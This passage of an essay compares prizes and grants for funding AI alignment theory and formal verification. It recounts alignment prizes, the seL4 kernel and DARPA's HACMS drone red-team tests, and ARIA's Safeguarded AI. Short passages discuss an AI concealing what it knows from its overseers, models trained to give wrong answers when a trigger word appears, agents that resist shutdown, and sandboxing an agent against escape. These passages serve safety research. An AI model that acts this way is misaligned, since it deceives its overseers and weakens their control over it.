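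Medals had a larger effect than money. The average cash award covered only about a third of the price of a single machine, but winners could advertise the Society's approval to farmers. A theorist has nothing similar to sell, so a medal for a theorem would have to motivate her by helping her get a job or a grant.

*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, is less encouraging. Inventors with commercially valuable work usually patented it and ignored the prizes. This matters less for theorems, which can't be patented, but a good interpretability researcher may prefer a company salary to the chance of winning a prize.

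The best-known evidence on grants comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Hughes institute chooses people rather than projects, supports them for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health grants pay for specified projects, have short review cycles and are seldom renewed after failure.

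Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the scientists in the comparison group who most resembled the Hughes investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's work changed afterwards. The Hughes investigators produced about twice as many papers among the most cited 5 percent in their fields and moved into new subjects more often. They also wrote more papers that hardly anyone cited, as one would expect of people who take more risks.

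The study does not prove that tolerance of failure caused the difference. The appointment also brings money and prestige, and the institute may have noticed promise that did not show up in a scientist's record. The institute chose people who had already done excellent work. A funder of agent foundations has few such people to choose from, so long grants there would be riskier.

### The alignment prizes so far

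In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev announced the AI Alignment Prize, with money from Paul Christiano. Any publicly posted work that improved understanding of alignment could win. The first round attracted more than 40 entries, and the organisers raised the total award from $5,000 to $15,000. They ran three more rounds in 2018 and paid out $60,000 altogether, but the last round had only 10 entries and they did not hold another.

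Researchers built on several winning entries. Scott Garrabrant won for a list of ways a measure can become unreliable once someone tries to maximise it, and he and David Manheim turned it into a widely cited paper. Alexander Turner won for a method of discouraging AI systems from having large, unnecessary effects on their surroundings, which he and colleagues later tested in a more complicated simulated world. However, Garrabrant already worked at MIRI and might well have written his list without the prize.

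The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered much more money for work on a specific question. It imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief places a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, so a person watching the video sees nothing wrong, but the AI has worked out that the diamond is gone. ARC asked how to train the AI to report what it knows instead of what the person would believe, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge.

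In early 2022 ARC invited proposals, received 197, and tried to think of a case in which each would fail. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but ARC had not expected a full solution and paid for ideas that forced it to think of new objections. Later researchers built more on the problem than on the winning proposals. In 2023, for example, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, and showed that they could often recover the right answer from the models' internal activity.

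ARC's contest also identified people who could do alignment research. One winner, Sam Marks, was a doctoral student in mathematics who later joined Anthropic and worked on uncovering information hidden in models.

Later in 2022 a project called Alignment Awards advertised $100,000 contests on two questions and received more than a hundred entries. One question was how to prevent a trained system from competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. The other, based on a 2015 MIRI paper, was how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button and neither stops them from pressing it nor tricks them into it.

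The philosopher Elliott Thornley won with an answer to the shutdown question. He proposed an agent that prefers two coins to one when it will run for the same time either way, but has no preference between running for a short time and a long time. Such an agent would not give up any coins to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button. Thornley and colleagues later trained simple simulated agents to behave this way. This is probably the best example of a prize entry that grew into a research programme, though Thornley already had a university post to support him.

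Theorists have also offered small bounties for precisely stated problems. In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for answering either of two questions about filling in a table of numbers from a few known entries. An entrant could win with a fast enough method or with a proof, under a standard assumption, that no such method exists. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 to anyone who settled a conjecture about when two sets of data share a simple summary. By comparison, OpenAI offered a total of $500,000 that year to people who found new kinds of bad behaviour in one of its open-weight models, a task that needed no theory.

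None of these prizes had a comparison group like the farm machinery not yet up for a prize, so we cannot tell how much extra research they produced. The record does suggest that a few hundred thousand dollars can get capable people to spend weeks on a new question, and that most of those who continue for years have a salary from another source.

### Definitions and proofs

The difference between ARC's two offers suggests how to divide work between prizes and grants. In 2022 ARC's staff had to read each proposal and raise objections to it, because nobody had a precise definition of reporting what a system knows. In 2023 ARC could tell entrants exactly what would count as an answer.

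| Task | Strand | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a program meets a written specification | Formal verification | Prize |
| Prove or refute an exact conjecture about neural networks | Interpretability theory | Prize |
| Specify what honesty means for a language model | Formal verification | Grant |
| Decide what counts as an explanation of a network | Interpretability theory | Grant |
| Define an agent that accepts correction | Agent foundations | Grant |

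A definition is hard to reward because its quality becomes clear only after others have tried to use it. A researcher may need to abandon several definitions before finding a good one, and a grant lets her keep working after each failure.

Some problems in agent foundations can be stated as a list of requirements, as MIRI's shutdown problem was. An entrant could win by designing an agent that meets them all or by proving that no agent can. A prize can work once someone has written such a list, but it won't help if the list leaves out the most important requirement.

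### When AI systems write the proofs

Wolfskehl's prize attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, and mathematicians had to read them by hand. AI systems now write proofs with little human effort, so a prize for a theorem could attract far more. Checking a thousand entries at 20 hours each would take one referee about ten years of full-time work.

The sponsor can avoid this by stating the problem in Lean and accepting only proofs that Lean has checked. It could then pay the first valid entry the same day. Attempts that take little time also help entrants who could not spend a year on a problem.

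When software can check a proof, the main difficulty is stating the problem correctly. In late 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using the proof-checking language Lean. The proof was correct, but the formal statement left out a condition, which made it easier to prove than the version mathematicians cared about. A prize sponsor could lose its money through the same kind of mistake, so it should pay several experts to look for loopholes before announcing the prize, and perhaps offer a small reward to anyone who finds one afterwards.

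Contests that need human judges can borrow a rule from the Royal Agricultural Society, which charged non-members an entry fee and refunded it if the judges found the machine to be genuinely new, even if it didn't work. A refundable deposit of $200 would matter little to someone with a serious idea but would discourage people from submitting a hundred machine-written essays.

If attempts are cheap, a prize may also be unnecessary. Suppose that one attempt costs $1,000 in computing and has a 2 percent chance of success, independent of the others. A funder who buys up to 100 attempts, and stops at the first proof, has an 87 percent chance of success and spends about $43,000 on average. Offering a $100,000 prize would cost more unless outsiders had better models or better ideas than the funder could buy. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model suggest that the outsiders most likely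 to have better models are AI companies, so a large prize might go to a company that has little need for the money. The funder would still get its theorem, but the people who state the problems would still need grants.

### Mixing a salary with a reward

Funders can also combine grants and prizes. Arrow noted that insurers often cover only part of a loss so customers still have a reason to be careful, and called this a compromise that gives up something on both sides. Gallini and Scotchmer likewise concluded that a sponsor choosing among firms of unknown efficiency generally does best with a mix of fixed payments and prizes.

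Suppose Sally could earn $70,000 a year elsewhere. Working hard on a proof would raise her chance of finding it within the year from 10 to 40 percent, but she would want another $15,000 for the extra effort. The table shows the smallest payments that would persuade her, assuming she cares only about her average income.

| Payment | Certain income | Extra for a proof | Chance of a proof | Average cost to the funder |
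|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $70,000 | None | 10% | $70,000 |
| Prize | None | $212,500 | 40% | $85,000 |
| Salary and bonus | $65,000 | $50,000 | 40% | $85,000 |

The bonus has to be at least $50,000, because working hard raises Sally's chance of getting it by only 30 percentage points. The mixture costs the funder no more than the prize does, and it lets her pay her rent if she fails. In practice the prize would have to be larger than the table shows, since few people would accept a 60 percent chance of earning nothing for a year.

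Milestone bonuses work the same way if both sides can agree on the milestones in advance. They suit a long verification project, where the funder can pay for each part of a program as the proof checker accepts it. They work badly for exploratory theory because the best result may not be the planned one, as with the transistor.

Another mixture is the matching grant, where the applicant pays part of the cost. Rietzke (2015) showed that matching grants can separate good projects from bad ones when the funder can't tell them apart, since people who know their project is weak are less willing to put their own money into it. Few independent theorists have the money to do this, but AI companies that apply for public support do, so a matching requirement makes more sense for them.

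A funder who can't describe a good result in advance can reward it afterwards. Silk weavers in eighteenth-century Lyon could ask a committee to pay them for an improvement they had already made, and the committee based the reward partly on how many other weavers had adopted it. A modern fund could pay theorists when other researchers or AI companies use their work. In 2015 Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried a small scheme of this kind, buying "certificates of impact" from people who had already finished useful projects.

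Paying for a result only once people use it keeps the funder from rewarding results that nobody wants. In the 1990s a group of American electric companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator if the winner sold 250,000 of them. Whirlpool won the design contest but sold only about 200,000, so it never received the money. The rule would be harsh for alignment theory, because a company may ignore a good method for reasons the theorist can't control, and a result in agent foundations may have no users for years.

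Researchers also have to believe that the money will come. John Harrison spent decades building a clock that let sailors work out their longitude at sea, then argued with the British authorities until 1773 over the £20,000 prize. Delay matters even more when the deadline is close. If the median deadline is two years away, a payment due in five years has only an 18 percent chance of arriving before it. A fund that pays for finished alignment theory would therefore do better to pay something within a few months of publication and add more if other researchers use the result.

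## The seL4 kernel and DARPA's HACMS programme: publicly funded formal verification

The seL4 kernel is a well-documented case of governments paying for mathematical proofs about software that companies had not supplied. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian institute, wrote the kernel, which is the core of an operating system, and proved that its code follows a precise specification. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later paid to put the kernel into a drone and a helicopter and hired professional hackers to attack them.

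A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. On a phone running a browser and a banking app, the kernel controls when each one runs and keeps each out of the other's memory. A fault in the browser usually damages only the browser, but nothing protects the phone from a fault in the kernel. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code. A microkernel is smaller because it keeps only the parts that need full control and leaves the rest, such as file storage, to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

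### What the team proved

Testing alone can miss serious faults even in tiny programs. Suppose a program divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, and then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs every line without trouble. But the program fails if x is 0 and y is −1, because it then divides by zero. Trying to prove that the program never fails would expose this fault, because a proof has to cover every input.

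Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in *seL4*, described the kernel in three ways: what it must do, how it must do it, and the C code itself. They proved that the C code always follows the second description, and that the second never allows anything the first forbids. Suppose a browser and a music player are ready to run, the browser has higher priority, and a third program is waiting for a key press. The first description allows the kernel to run the browser, the music player or nothing, while the second requires it to run the browser. The kernel therefore can't run the waiting program by mistake.

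The researchers wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step. The proof implies that the kernel will never crash, freeze during a request or write outside the memory it is supposed to use, whatever the programs running on it do. Proving that the C code matched the second description uncovered 160 bugs, and testing and other methods had caught only 16 of them.

These guarantees depend on Klein and colleagues' assumptions that the hardware worked, that the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct, and that the compiler translated the C code faithfully. Their proof covered only a single processor core and left out timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long its own requests take.

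The team later removed some of these assumptions. According to *seL4 in Australia* (2020), the team proved that the compiled program behaves like the C code on one family of processors, so nobody had to trust the compiler for those processors. It also proved that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. Verification of the multicore version and of protection against timing channels was still unfinished in 2026.

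### What it cost

Klein and colleagues counted the work in person-years, each being one person's work for a year.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Specification, design, code and testing | 2.5 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse | 9 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |

The proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C. By a standard formula, building a similar kernel without any proof would take 4 person-years. The team expected that building and proving a new kernel would take anyone about 8 person-years, 2 for the kernel and 6 for its proof.

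That estimate explains why a company might prefer to wait. If a person-year costs $200,000, the first proof costs about $4 million and the second $1.2 million. A company that goes first spends an extra $2.8 million, largely on tools and experience that its competitors can use if it publishes them. If it keeps them secret, other researchers have to pay to develop them again. Nobody has tested the team's estimate directly. Yale's CertiKOS took only one person-year, but it was much smaller and ran noticeably slower than unverified software.

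Verification costs continue after the proof is finished. Adding a simple new request to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of proof work. A change to less than 5 percent of the code, made to speed up communication between programs, broke assumptions used throughout the proof and took about a person-year to verify again. Keeping the proof valid as features are added therefore requires continued funding.

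### Why vendors had not done it

The Australian government funded NICTA, partly through the Australian Research Council. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, explained why commercial vendors rarely pay for proofs of this kind. Proofs delay a product, and few people know how to write them. One 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide below 5,000. Society has also seldom held software companies responsible for the damage their bugs cause, so much of the benefit of preventing a bug goes to others.

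Car makers, for example, connected their vehicles to phone networks before securing them. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee and disabled its transmission while a journalist was driving it on a highway. The manufacturer had to recall 1.4 million vehicles, so vendors do bear some of the cost, but in this case only after outsiders had publicised the problem.

Companies pay for cheaper kinds of verification. Facebook built Infer, a tool that checks each change to its apps for a few types of error, usually in under ten minutes, before a programmer can add the change. The French evidence on research spending shows a similar pattern, with firms funding plenty of applied work and too little basic work. A vendor can profit from a tool that finds bugs in its current code, but it has much less reason to pay for a decade of work on proving a whole kernel correct.

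### The HACMS programme

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 and ran for three 18-month phases. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the programme aimed to create tools for building software with machine-checked proofs, and to distribute them widely for military and commercial use. A press report, Paganini's *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow* (2014), put the cost at $60 million over four years. That figure may be unreliable, because the article also wrongly says that HACMS produced seL4, which was complete before the programme began.

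Fisher and her colleagues, who managed HACMS, wrote that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. Australian and French research was therefore the cheap first stage of a real option. It showed that formal verification could work, and the United States then invested much more. Neither Australia nor France could have planned on that, and most of the military benefit went to the United States.

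The researchers worked on a small quadcopter with a publicly available design and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA's attackers, the Red Team, had the source code and all the design documents, which real attackers rarely have, but were not allowed to tamper with the hardware.

| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, source code and documents | Took over the quadcopter in flight, and could have crashed or diverted the helicopter |
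| Quadcopter after phase 1 | The same | Could not break in |
| Both vehicles after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of one section of the onboard computer | Destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flight |
| Helicopter, February 2017 | Rogue camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some systems, but the helicopter flew safely |

In the first test, the Red Team told the quadcopter to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then took control of the quadcopter. The researchers, who called themselves the Air Team, responded by rewriting much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would reject any message without valid credentials.

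In the second phase, the HACMS team put seL4 on the helicopter's computer that handled communications and flight plans. seL4 divided the computer into two sections, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary copy of Linux running the camera program. The Red Team received administrator rights over the Linux section, as though it had already hacked that section, and still could not break out of it. A safety pilot aboard noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

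*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by Klein and other members of the seL4 team, reports that Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. They first ran the old software inside a sealed compartment on seL4, then split it into several compartments and rewrote only the most important ones. Engineers without special training in proofs could therefore use seL4's guarantees, which greatly reduces the cost of each new application.

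These accounts come from people who ran or worked on the programme, although the attackers were outside professionals. Six weeks without a successful attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because a better attacker might find something the Red Team missed. Most of the software on the vehicles had no proof, and the argument connecting the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was partly informal. The method works for dangers that engineers can prevent by keeping parts of a system separate. It doesn't prevent an enemy from jamming the radio or show that the critical software makes good decisions.

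The results impressed American lawmakers enough that a defence authorisation act directed the Pentagon to study the methods HACMS had developed, according to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*.

### Australia stops paying

NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics released seL4 and its proofs as open-source software in 2014. NICTA later became part of Data61, a unit of the national science agency CSIRO. In 2020 the team set up a non-profit foundation to support the kernel.

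In 2021 CSIRO disbanded the research group behind seL4 and told its staff that they would move to artificial intelligence projects or lose their jobs. A spokesperson called formal methods "a mature area of technology" that was well supported outside CSIRO, according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, said that creating the seL4 Foundation had been wise in hindsight.

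The University of New South Wales, where Heiser is a professor, paid for six months of work while he looked for other money. He told iTnews (*UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*) that the group had lost more than half its members over the previous year. The Chinese car maker Li Auto and a Singaporean government agency had reportedly shown interest in acquiring the team. The foundation and Proofcraft, a company founded by former members of the group, now help maintain and extend the proofs, and Heiser's group continues its research at the university.

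CSIRO had a reasonable argument for stopping. The kernel worked and was free to use, and governments usually expect companies to pay for developing a proven technology. But important research remained unfinished, and the existing proofs needed constant maintenance. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Heiser's Trustworthy Systems group, gives their length as nearly a million lines. The group's skills were also much harder to replace than its code, which anyone could copy.

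Other governments took on much of the cost. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes work for DARPA, the US Air Force, the US Army and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has worked on seL4 since 2016. Each country can benefit from what the others fund, so each has some reason to let the others pay.

### Use and obstacles in 2026

Companies use seL4 too. The Chinese car maker NIO presented its SkyOS vehicle software at the summit. ABB, which makes control equipment for power and transport systems, described its evaluation of a platform built on seL4. Military contractors are putting the kernel into satellites and small robots. For comparison, QNX, a commercial microkernel without a comparable proof, runs in more than 275 million cars, according to another summit abstract.

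The organisers of a panel on regulation described a deadlock. Nobody will invest in better tools and training until there is a market, the market won't grow until regulators require verification, and regulators won't require it until the tools and the supply of experts are mature. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that sells an operating system based on seL4, put more of the blame on his own field, citing a history of overpromising, tools that are painful to use, and researchers who stay in the laboratory instead of supporting customers.

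European rules may help break the deadlock. The Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full from December 2027, and a product that follows one of the official standards will count as complying with it. The draft standard for operating systems originally didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would have had to produce weaker evidence as well. June Andronick, who works for both Proofcraft and the foundation, proposed three additions that recognise proofs. The drafting body accepted them, but the standard was not yet final.

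seL4's small market share doesn't show what its proof is worth to society. Customers can use the verified kernel for free and mostly choose something else, but they also choose a kernel for its features, hardware support and technical help, none of which the proof supplies. Buyers will also pay too little for security if part of the benefit goes to other people, as it may when a secure car protects other drivers. Still, nobody has calculated the social return on seL4, so the small market share could be a sign that vendors were right to stay away.

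### What carries over to AI

The team could prove seL4 correct because the kernel was small and they could specify exactly what it should do. Large language models are far larger, and their correct behaviour has no such exact specification.

Even for ordinary software, verification takes more work when it is harder to specify what the program should do. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about 3 person-years, while seL4's design and proof took 13. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a compiler's job is easy to state. The translated program must do what the original did. A kernel has no such short description, and a chatbot would be much harder still to specify.

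The seL4 team also designed the kernel to be easy to verify. It avoided concurrency inside the kernel and features of C that complicate reasoning. Fisher and colleagues concluded more generally that people should not try to verify existing software. AI companies do the opposite when they train a model first and then try to find out what it has learned. Some methods, such as the one DeepMind used to train provably robust image classifiers, build the guarantee into training, but only for narrow properties.

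The helicopter's design may apply to AI better than the kernel's proof does. Boeing's engineers assumed the camera software was hostile and put it where it could do little harm, without proving anything about it. An AI company could similarly run an AI agent in a sealed section and check each request it makes to the outside world. A verified kernel could make it harder for an agent to escape from a test, but it would not help if the company had left a network connection open by mistake.

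Isolation works less well when the danger lies in what the system is allowed to produce. Hacked camera software could at worst send false data to the flight planner, which checked the data before using it. An AI adviser is built to send advice, and a person who relies on it may be unable to tell good advice from bad. The kernel can guarantee that the message arrives unchanged, but it can't check whether the message is true.

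### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The closest current attempt to go further is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. According to Longterm Wiki, ARIA's website gives the programme's budget as £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project.

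*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets out the underlying idea. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions stay safe according to the model. The AI can propose any plan, but the plan goes ahead only if the proof succeeds, so nobody has to understand the AI itself.

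Suppose an AI controls a heater in a drug factory, and the tank must stay below 80 degrees. The controller reads a thermometer once a second and heats only if the reading is 77 or lower. The heater adds at most 2 degrees a second, so the tank can never exceed 79 degrees, and a computer can check a proof of this.

The main criticism is that such a proof is about the model, and the real tank may differ from it. If the thermometer reads 4 degrees too low, the controller will heat a tank that is really at 81 degrees, and the tank can reach 83 and overheat even though the proof contains no error. Andrew Dickson made a similar argument on LessWrong in 2024, and thought formal methods were unlikely to give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Such problems appear even with simple machines, which are far easier to model than biology or human behaviour. A speaker at the seL4 summit noted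 that manufacturers' datasheets for computer devices are often incorrect or incomplete, so a proof based on them may not hold for the device.

Supporters can reply that a model may include a margin for error, and that a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when the readings stop fitting the model. The HACMS vehicles had a verified monitor that kept them inside a set area, whatever their other software did. This is a good answer when there is a known safe state, such as a heater being off, but a weak one for an AI that gives medical advice or writes software for strangers, because nobody can list all the ways its output might cause harm.

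ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. In June 2025 it offered £18 million for a single team to lead the machine learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). Later that year it cancelled that part and put more effort into the mathematical tools. It also shifted the programme's applications mainly towards cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

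ARIA said it made the change in response to the rapid advance of frontier AI. That is plausible, because public money for training a specialised proof-writing model adds little if AI companies' general models are learning to write proofs anyway. ARIA funds only what is unlikely to happen without it, as Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, states. The change also moves the programme back towards software security, where HACMS succeeded and where a mathematical model can closely match the real system.

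### AI systems that write the proofs

The public release of seL4's proofs gave AI researchers a large set of examples for training and testing. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools. The model proposes proof steps, and the tools repair bad steps and finish the easy parts. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Another system, tested earlier in 2026 on 660 of seL4's important theorems, proved about 52 percent, compared with 27 percent for the previous attempt.

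Isabelle would reject a faulty proof from either system, but the benchmarks start from theorems that people have already stated. Klein and colleagues spent 80 percent of the effort in their first stage on invariants, which are facts that must remain true after everything the kernel does. One is that no two objects overlap in memory. Much of that work is discovering which facts the proof needs.

Suppose that half of the 11 person-years spent on seL4's own proof went into deciding what to prove, and half into writing the proofs. If an AI wrote 77.6 percent of the proofs and all were equally hard, the total would fall to about 6.7 person-years. If that 77.6 percent were the easier proofs and had taken only 40 percent of the writing time, the total would fall to 8.8. The saving would be 20 to 39 percent, much less than the benchmark score might lead one to expect. It would be larger if AI could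 also find the invariants.

The verification company Galois found a similar division of labour in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*: Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to act as its project manager. Maintenance may be harder to automate. *Agent-Based Automated Proof Engineering in Real Formal Libraries* (Li, 2025) notes that most tests use isolated theorems, whereas people who maintain large proofs have to extend and reorganise them, and repair them when something else changes. Li proposes a benchmark built from real changes to proof libraries. Better results on such a benchmark would matter a great deal for seL4, where one small change took a person-year.

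Cheaper proofs would make verification worth paying for at more firms, and AI is also making it riskier to leave software unverified. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, told the seL4 summit that AI analysis of code had gone from producing useless reports in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities a year later. Companies that could once rely on attackers missing a fault may start paying for proofs themselves, so public funders could leave more routine verification to them.

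Public money could then go mainly to deciding what to prove. In a DARPA-funded project led by Collins Aerospace, AI agents already write designs, code and proofs for systems built on seL4, and people step in at set points to choose the properties to prove, check that they are the right ones and audit the results.
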